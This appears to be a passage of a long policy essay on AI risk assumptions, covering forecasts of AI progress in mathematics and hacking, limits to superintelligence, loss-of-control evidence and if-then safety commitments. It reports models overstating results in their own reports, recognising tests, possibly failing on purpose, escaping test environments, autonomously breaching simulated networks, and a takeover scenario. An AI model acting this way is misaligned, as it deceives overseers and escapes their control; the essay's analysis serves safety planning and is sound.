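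The experiments are large and give good reason to doubt that reading frightening news once distracts people from bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about credibility, because participants read the warnings only once, never saw one turn out to be wrong, and weren't asked whether they trusted the people giving them. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing years of public argument.

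*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that a warning would be more likely to distract from present harms if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down those harms. Warnings about near-omnipotent AI easily meet the first two conditions, but an advocate can avoid the third.

Polls suggest that the public still wants precautions. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But people could give that answer because they fear data theft, and they could support safety rules while distrusting the people who campaign for them.

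### What policymakers believe

None of these studies measured policymakers' trust in safety advocates. Their participants were residents of tornado-prone areas, students, and people recruited online. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results on distraction leave open whether warnings about extinction affect funding, regulators' attention, or institutions' agendas.

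Policymakers' public statements are weak evidence on this question, but they show that policymakers can reject an extreme claim about AI and still take other risks seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out, and worried that there were no early-warning indicators for them.

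American politicians reacted to the autumn warnings in opposite ways. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. As evidence, he cited admissions by the people building AI that it could threaten humanity. Sanders saw a reason to believe the warnings in the fact that they came from AI developers, which had made Bremmer suspicious. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so the posts may have given him a better argument without changing his mind.

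An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could show legislators' staff the same proposal, such as compulsory outside testing. They could randomly vary whether its author justifies it by the risk of extinction or of cyberattacks, and whether the author works for an AI company. They could then remind half the staff of a failed warning, such as the one about GPT-2, and ask all of them how much they trust the author. If even the reminded staff trusted the author at least as much when the justification was extinction, fear of losing credibility would be a poor reason to avoid strong claims.

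### Warnings that are too weak

An advocate who understates the danger can lose credibility too. A third group in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment received forecasts that often failed to warn of extreme weather. Like the group that received false alarms, they ended up trusting the forecasts less than the group with accurate ones did. But they also became more cautious. In the final round, they offered 349 points for protection when a warning came, compared with 330 in the accurate group, and 202 points when no warning came, compared with 170.

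After a missed danger, people may therefore take more precautions, whereas after a false alarm they take fewer. But the added caution would be little help if the missed danger were a catastrophe. People in the experiment lost only some points and could play another round.

Warnings about AI may well be too weak, since progress has often outrun forecasts. Coxon also claimed, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, that many executives and senior researchers try "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, some of the people whom Bremmer suspects of exaggerating are understating their fears. They may sound more credible for now, but if a disaster comes, the public will want to know why they said less than they believed.

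The weather research offers a partial solution to this dilemma. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open with the public. Following this advice, an AI researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster would say 10%, give the reasons and the deadline, and name the evidence that would change the estimate. Opponents might still drop the number when they repeat the warning, but the researcher could point to a written record.

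## Have capability assumptions been too high or too low?

A strong assumption about AI capabilities wastes effort only if it exceeds what AI can do during the period a plan covers. A patch that protects a server for two years only has to withstand the AI of those two years. A theory of safe design that takes 20 years to develop has to suit the AI of the 2040s, about which people know much less. The same assumption can be far too strong for the patch and about right for the theory.

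Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, especially in mathematics and hacking. But AI has failed at tasks that would be easy for a near-omnipotent system, and some of its limits come from the physical world rather than a lack of intelligence.

### Forecasts and results

In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament to forecast long-term dangers to humanity. Some were experts on those dangers and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more despite their good records on other subjects, according to the institute's *What did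 forecasters get right and wrong*.

The institute later set up a standing panel on AI, called LEAP. Its *Wave 2* (2025) describes a survey of 277 experts in August and September 2025. The experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives their median estimate as 60% by 2040.

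On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof came before 2040, as the experts thought likely, but much earlier than their forecast implied. A 60% chance by 2040 means only about a 7% chance by November 2026 if they thought the chance was the same every year, and even less if they expected AI to improve.

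People working in the field were also cautious. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems, using computing power that would have cost customers about $2,000. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problems "yet", a limit that held for about three months.

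Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The recent record of underestimates covers only a few years, in which companies spent more and more on computing power, and forecasts could prove too high again if that spending stopped.

FrontierMath, a set of math tests from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a hard test can become easy for AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the top level as 50 research problems that can take experts weeks to solve. The best model scored about 5% when the test came out in July 2025 and 13% later that year. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that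 no AI had solved before.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used to test models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and only 25% of those it had. The samples are small, but if OpenAI had used its access to cheat, the model would have scored higher on the problems OpenAI had seen than on the rest.

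Astra did far worse on unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3%, or about two. A model can get nearly full marks on the hardest available exam and still fail to solve most open research problems. A larger budget might have raised the score, and so might help from a mathematician, such as the guidance Alpöge gave Claude on the Riemann hypothesis until the last stages. The 3% measures what Astra could do alone and cheaply in 2026, which is a poor guide to what AI will do in 2028.

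### The hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could manage was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that to every 4.7 months.

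Even the second estimate was too slow. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, it predicts that a model in May 2026 would complete tasks of about 52 minutes, while the first predicts 32 minutes. By then, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is rough because six tasks is a small sample, AISI estimated some of the human times instead of measuring them, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released. But those problems are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

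AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished the 32-step attack called The Last Ones. These are the results since then:

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
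| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building the test network Zero Energy and, unlike in its earlier networks, left no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and progress still exceeded them. AISI underestimated AI hacking ability even though few organisations had better evidence that it was growing quickly.

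The jump from no successes to a perfect record may still fit Google DeepMind's assumption that general ability will rise fairly smoothly, because a test that counts only complete attacks can make steady improvement look sudden. If a model must succeed at all 20 steps of an attack, raising its chance of success at each step from 80% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 1% to 82%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found more gradual gains on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results support the idea of smooth progress, but the owner of a network still cares whether the whole attack works.

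Neither model solved any challenge in Elite, Irregular's top category. The researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that same September that AI would soon be able to "hack anything", but on this evidence it could not yet.

Zero Energy was also easier than a well-defended company would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers outside them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on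 their own.

A planner in 2025 who assumed that AI would not get much better at hacking was badly wrong. A planner who assumed that AI would be able to break into any network by the end of 2026 was also wrong, but by less than most experts would have guessed.

### Where AI has fallen short

Many predictions of near-omnipotent AI depend on AI learning to improve itself. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested one part of this by asking models to invent a better way to train AI. People had recently found such a method, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully succeed. They already knew of the method, so their scores are little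 evidence of whether they could have invented it.

This is good evidence that mid-2026 models couldn't replace the people who have the best ideas in AI research, but weaker evidence that AI can't speed up its own development. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might progress beyond human level, notes that training has become more efficient mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. AI already helps with such changes by writing code and planning experiments.

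Early writers on superintelligence also assumed it would be enormously persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot secretly argued against each user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

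AI can already persuade better than skilled people when it argues openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up has fewer chances to make its case than one that starts the argument. AI can therefore be superhuman at persuasion in one setting and nearly useless in another. The assumption that it can talk anyone into anything goes well beyond both results. But neither study tested an AI that could spend months choosing its target and inventing a pretext.

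A third ability that people have feared for years is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers. AISI made that judgement before the summer of 2026, when models escaped from test environments and broke into several organisations, so it may be out of date.

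Attackers still need practical laboratory skill, one of the limits that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on, but the same article gives evidence that this is a smaller obstacle than it was. AISI found that novices could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that models were better than experts with PhDs at working out why an experiment had failed.

AI's strengths are uneven even in work done entirely on a computer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Mathematics and hacking may have improved so quickly because a computer can tell at once whether a proof is valid or a password is correct, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. It takes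 longer to find out whether a new training method is good or whether a voter has changed their mind. The pattern isn't perfect, since models have also become very good at open persuasion, but if it mostly holds, people shouldn't expect every ability to grow as fast as hacking has.

### Which limits could last?

Some limits would apply even to an AI far more intelligent than any person. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, list several and conclude that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. For example, signals can't travel faster than light, and no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

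Many of these limits are too remote to be useful to defenders. For example, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits per second before reaching that limit, so defenders can't count on it to restrict an AI's computing power. Limits on prediction, experiments and manufacturing are less remote, but each has a serious counterargument.

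Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An AI that measured today's weather 1,000 times more accurately could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Economies and societies may also be chaotic, in which case no AI could write a detailed plan for taking over the world and expect events to follow it.

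But an AI wouldn't need a plan that depends on long-range prediction. A good general can't predict a whole war either, and wins by reacting to events better than the enemy does. Chaos also limits how far ahead the defenders can see, so it helps them only if the AI's plan requires long-range prediction and theirs doesn't.

Experiments are a stronger constraint. Cells take time to grow and chemicals take time to react, however quickly a scientist thinks. If thinking takes up a fraction 1 − *f* of a research project and experiments take up the rest, an AI that thinks *s* times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of

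1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/*f*. If experiments take up half of a project's time, even instant thought only halves its length. If they take up a tenth, a ten-year project still takes one year.

The weakness in this argument is that *f* isn't fixed. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more capable AI might choose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. It could also run many experiments at once, or replace some with simulations. They acknowledge that nobody can yet simulate living organisms or whole societies precisely enough to replace real experiments. Experiments would therefore probably slow down an AI trying to develop a new disease, but not one looking for flaws in software, because it can run a program thousands of times a minute.

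Genewein and colleagues also discuss a more speculative limit, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already worked out, such as force and cause. The researchers doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If AI can't form new concepts from raw observations, it may remain limited by what people already understand. The Riemann proof is some evidence against a low barrier, since it went beyond anything mathematicians had achieved, but it started from concepts they had developed. The researchers add that even if the barrier exists, millions of fast AI systems working together could do far more than any group of people.

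The third limit is manufacturing. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and an AI that needs a factory has to get one from people or build it with machines they have made. The best-known scenario for getting around this limit comes from a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky. A superintelligent AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to companies that make them to order, and gets a person to mix the results. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once.

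Part of this is known to be possible, because a bacterium is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself, in some species in about 20 minutes. People disagree about whether an AI could design something much more powerful than a bacterium and have it work after little or no testing. Critics say this would require a chain of extremely difficult inventions, each of which would normally take years of laboratory work. They add that people control nearly all the world's resources and can survive and fight without computers or electricity.

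Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he offered the scenario as a minimum, and that a smarter AI would find something better. This makes the scenario hard to refute, because showing that one route is blocked doesn't show that all of them are. But the scenario also adds little evidence of its own, because a route that may not work gives doubters no reason to believe that an AI could find one that does. Genewein and colleagues take neither side. They think it uncertain whether even a superintelligence could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots, and say that the limits on their list don't settle such questions.

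Rivals may limit an AI more than physics does. An AI trying to seize power would have to defeat people who had nearly equal AI systems, so its lead over those systems would matter more than its absolute ability. This is a good reason to doubt that a single system could take over soon after reaching human level, unless one developer gets far ahead or the rival systems are also misaligned.

### The evidence for loss of control

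Evidence that AI is improving quickly isn't evidence that people will lose control of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies for evidence of eight abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate.

Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study was inadequate on any of these criteria, they classed its evidence as speculative. If most of its ratings were cautionary, they classed the ability as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the results were evidence for or against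 it. Only studies with mostly good ratings could support a stronger verdict.

They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible". They gave the same rating to six of the eight properties, including strategic deception, which had the most evidence. They rated autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation, weakly implausible. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

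"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. The reviewers say the risk may be serious even though the studies are poor. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. But responsible researchers can't let a model try to escape into the real world to see whether it succeeds, so the evidence for the most dangerous abilities might not get a better rating until after an accident.

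The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025, and its verdict on situational awareness now seems outdated. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, describes Apollo Research's testing of Claude 4.6, a 2026 model. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that the testers couldn't treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it is the part that matters most to people who rely on tests.

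Bengio and colleagues agree with the review that AI's ability to undermine human control is growing, but they conclude that it is still insufficient for a loss of control. The assumption that AI could already take over would therefore have been too strong in mid-2026.

### What a failed test leaves open

The Singapore Consensus also warns that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The testers may have used the wrong instructions, given it too little computing power or stopped too soon, or the model may have failed on purpose. AISI limits how much text the models it tests can process in each short hacking task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

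Testers can also miss a capability by chance. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%. An attacker who makes many more attempts than the testers did could succeed even if the rate is far lower.

This supports conservative assumptions, but only up to a point. A test result that sets a lower bound on a model's ability doesn't always set one on the damage the model would do outside the test. In Zero Energy, AISI probably understated Astra's ability, since a larger budget or a human partner might have helped it. But the test also overstated the danger to a well-run company, because the network had no defenders and the models started from a better position than AISI intended. A planner has to correct for both errors, and a bigger safety margin corrects for only the first.

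Even without an upper bound, higher figures are not all equally likely. A tester who has seen a model solve two of 68 open problems can't rule out that it could solve 20 with more help. That is some reason to plan for 20, much less reason to plan for all 68, and hardly any reason to plan for a model that can solve every problem.

### Too high for now or too high for good

An assumption about AI's capabilities can be too high for now because AI lacks a skill it may soon acquire. Its failures to invent a training method, keep control of a hacked computer or solve an Elite challenge are examples. Comparable limits in mathematics and hacking have lasted between a few months and a couple of years, so a defence that depends on such a limit needs a date after which it is no longer relied on.

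High cost is a temporary limit too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls to a quarter or less of its previous level each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Haigh expects the gap between companies and the public to close even sooner in hacking, because he expects models comparable to Astra to become free to download during 2027.

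An assumption will always be too high if it requires something that no amount of intelligence can provide, such as a reliable weather forecast for a given day next year. Few assumptions in AI safety require anything so clearly impossible. Most of the disputed ones, including Yudkowsky's microscopic factories, concern things that physics may allow, but nobody knows how to do them or how long they would take.

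Fast progress also doesn't have to end in near-omnipotence. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can manage had started at 16 minutes and doubled every 4.7 months for five years, it would have grown about 7,000-fold, to roughly 1,900 hours, or about a year's work for one expert. AI is already ahead of this trend, and a company could run thousands of copies, so it would be a formidable attacker. But it would still need a flaw to exploit and a connection to the network, and to make a biological virus it would also have to wait for cells to grow.

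## How can planners stay cautious at lower cost?

Planners can keep much of the protection they get from assuming near-omnipotent AI if they make that assumption only for the few decisions that need it. A government that fears such an AI doesn't have to base every decision on that fear, such as whether to patch a web server or allow a slightly better chatbot. It can try to learn more before committing itself and, when it can't learn enough, prefer choices it could later reverse. But every such method relies on some limit to what AI can do or how fast it improves, and fails if the planner has misjudged that limit.

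### What better information is worth

The imaginary funder with 10 units of money expected to gain 24 points by spending everything on mitigations. If the funder could find out in advance which kind of AI was coming, they would choose theory in the near-omnipotent case, gaining 10 points, and mitigations in the bounded case, gaining 30. Their expected gain would then be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 points. Finding out adds only 2 points because four times out of five the funder would choose mitigations anyway.

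The answer is worth far more if catastrophe in the near-omnipotent case counts eight times as much. Theory then gains 80 weighted points in that case, and without the answer the two plans tie at an average of 24. With the answer, planners can choose the better plan for each case, which raises the average to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, a gain of 16 points. Testing is worth most when the choice between plans is close, because the result is then most likely to change a decision that matters.

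Real tests make mistakes. The table shows the funder's average gain with tests of different accuracy. An 80% accurate test is right 80% of the time in each of the two cases.

| Test | Both catastrophes count equally | Near-omnipotent catastrophe counts 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 |
| Right 80% of the time | 24 | 33.6 |
| Right 90% of the time | 24.2 | 36.8 |
| Always right | 26 | 40 |

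In the middle column, the 80% test is worthless because even a result indicating near-omnipotent AI would raise the probability of it to only 50%, below the two-thirds at which theory becomes the better choice. In the right-hand column, the funder could spend up to 4 of the 10 units on a perfect test without being worse off.

No existing test can show how capable AI will be in the 2040s, but researchers can look for partial evidence, such as whether AI can invent better training methods without help. That evidence is useful only if it arrives while the funder still has money to redirect. If the funder in the right-hand column spends half the money now and half after a perfect test, the average gain is 32 points, halfway between the gain from knowing nothing and the gain from knowing everything from the start.

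### Which decisions can people reverse?

A planner can also make stronger assumptions about AI when a decision would be harder to reverse. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so a developer should consider what attackers might do with them years later. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can change its safeguards, as Anthropic did twice with Fable 5 in its first two months. Such a company can make weaker assumptions about future attackers, and its customers can use the model in the meantime.

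Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly separates reversible from irreversible threats when assessing the company's internal use of AI. But being able to reverse a decision helps only if someone notices the problem before it does too much damage. If a faulty safeguard allows £1 million of fraud a day and takes 30 days to fix, the loss is £30 million, but if the same fault helps one person release a virus, fixing it the next day may achieve nothing.

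Whether people can reverse a decision also depends on the AI's abilities. A company can switch off a model only if the model hasn't copied itself to computers the company doesn't control. If an AI could reliably do this, running it for the first time would be as irreversible as publishing its weights. Planners who assume near-omnipotence will therefore see almost every decision about such an AI as irreversible, so reserving the strictest precautions for irreversible decisions won't reduce the precautions they take. Other planners can still use this approach and be most careful before they train or first run a model much more capable than the last one.

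### Rules that wait for evidence

Many AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if it shows a certain ability. Companies therefore don't take on the burden of a safeguard until a model is close to needing it. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, because research rigorous enough to settle the details could easily take decades.

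Triggers work best when people can easily tell whether AI has reached them. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests two: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. It also suggests that security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can wait until jobs or productivity change.

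A trigger also has to allow time to build the safeguard. Suppose the length of hacking task that AI can manage doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, and the safeguard takes a year to build. Task length would grow about sixfold during that year, so the trigger has to be at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If testers check only once a year, AI could pass the trigger the day after a test, and task length would grow about 34-fold before the safeguard was ready. With monthly tests, it would grow about sevenfold. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

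The calculation is sensitive to the speed of progress, which AISI itself underestimated. If ability doubled every 3 months, it would grow about 20-fold in the same 13 months, and a trigger at a seventh of the dangerous level would be far too late. Planners who use triggers therefore need a conservative assumption about how fast AI improves. They lose something by being conservative, because a very low trigger will restrict harmless models, but they lose much less than if they assumed that AI can already do anything.

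### When the test is late

The main objection to triggers is that a dangerous ability may arrive before any test detects it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

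This was a fairly quick review of Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers' reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on triggers. If the models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous, that protection weakens with every new model, and Anthropic might not notice when it is gone.

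Anthropic had a similar problem with its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it said it based this on what it expected from future models. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the warning came nearly four months late.

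Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a company that waits for proof that it has passed a twofold threshold could reach a threefold speed-up first. It would be safer to act when the upper end of the range passes the threshold, although the company would sometimes act before the threshold had been passed.

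The tests are also becoming less informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now get nearly full marks on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability, so those tests can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment is also limited by hidden abilities and by abilities that change suddenly as models grow. ai.rud.is adds that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and a trigger doesn't protect anyone if the safeguard it activates doesn't work.

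A company can also rewrite a commitment as the trigger gets closer. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop, even if its rivals didn't, unless it could show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Karnofsky wanted companies to revise their commitments often, but outsiders may find it hard to tell an improvement from a retreat. One remedy would be to let a company tighten its rules at any time but require outside approval to loosen them.

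### Restrictions that end unless someone renews them

An expiry date on a restriction limits how long it burdens people if it turns out to be unnecessary. Officials who want to keep the restriction have to justify it again with newer evidence. Without an expiry date, the people it harms have to persuade officials to remove it, and officials may see little benefit in taking that risk.

The drawback of an expiry date is that it may end a restriction people still need. Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction costs £1 million a month and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case the restriction prevents £10 million of harm a month. If officials know by the expiry date whether the danger is real, letting an unnecessary restriction end saves £0.8 million a month on average. But if they fail to renew a necessary one, the net loss is £9 million a month. The expiry date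 is worth having as long as officials fail to renew less than 44% of the time when the restriction is still needed. If the danger would cause £100 million of harm a month, that limit falls to 4%.

Expiry dates on restrictions suit moderate dangers better than catastrophic ones, unless officials are very reliable. The missed deadline for new US rules on screening DNA orders is a reason to doubt that they are. For catastrophic dangers, a legislature could instead keep the restriction in place until an agency completes a review, and set a deadline for the review.

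### A split portfolio of research

A funder who can't learn whether AI is near-omnipotent can fund both mitigations and theory. In the original example, moving 2 of the 10 units from mitigations to theory lowers the average gain from 24 points to 21.2, but raises the gain if AI is near-omnipotent from 0 to 2 points. That is poor value unless mitigations have diminishing returns.

Another reason to keep some theorists at work is that new researchers need years of training. If the evidence changed, a funder who had paid for no theory couldn't quickly get a lot of it. A small group can preserve what the field knows and train others when needed, which makes evidence that arrives late more useful.

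But a group as small as the one that worked on agent foundations may achieve nothing by itself. If theory needed at least 3 units of money to produce any result, spending 2 on it would give up 4.8 points of mitigations and gain nothing, unless the researchers could expand later. The mix of theory and practical work also only has to be right across all funders combined, so a funder who sees that others already pay for plenty of practical work might do the most good by spending everything on theory.

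### Building government capacity first

Governments can prepare to regulate AI without yet restricting much. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments hire experts, set up secure testing, gather information from AI companies and give regulators flexible legal powers. It argues that these preparations take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

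They oppose detailed rules for now because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home taping of music that the spread of personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules are also hard to change once people have organised themselves around them. Delaying the rules but building the capacity would save most of the cost of restrictions, and taxpayers would bear the rest.

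Winter and Bullock go much further, saying governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on this. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify a measure even with a 95% chance that it is a waste. This ignores opportunity cost. If the same money could buy a 10% chance of an equal improvement, spending it on the 5% chance would be a mistake, however important AI is. Skilled testers are scarce too, and one who works for a regulator can't also be checking software flaws. A competent testing agency is worth funding anyway, because it probably costs far less than withholding a useful model by mistake.

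Winter and Bullock also answer people who say that extinction is an infinite loss and so justifies strict rules immediately. They say that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the risk, because authoritarian states would continue, and that AI might prevent some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. The point about other catastrophes is a fair reply, since there may be infinite stakes on both sides. The point about authoritarian states has less force against an international agreement, though Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning the most advanced AI has no realistic chance soon.

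Capacity is no use if decision-makers ignore it. The US Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June, already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the end of that month, according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers had tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Requiring officials to get the centre's opinion before withdrawing a model, except in an emergency, might have shortened the 19-day shutdown. Capacity can also come too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level general AI within one to four years, which could be before much of this preparation is finished.

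### Scoring a jailbreak

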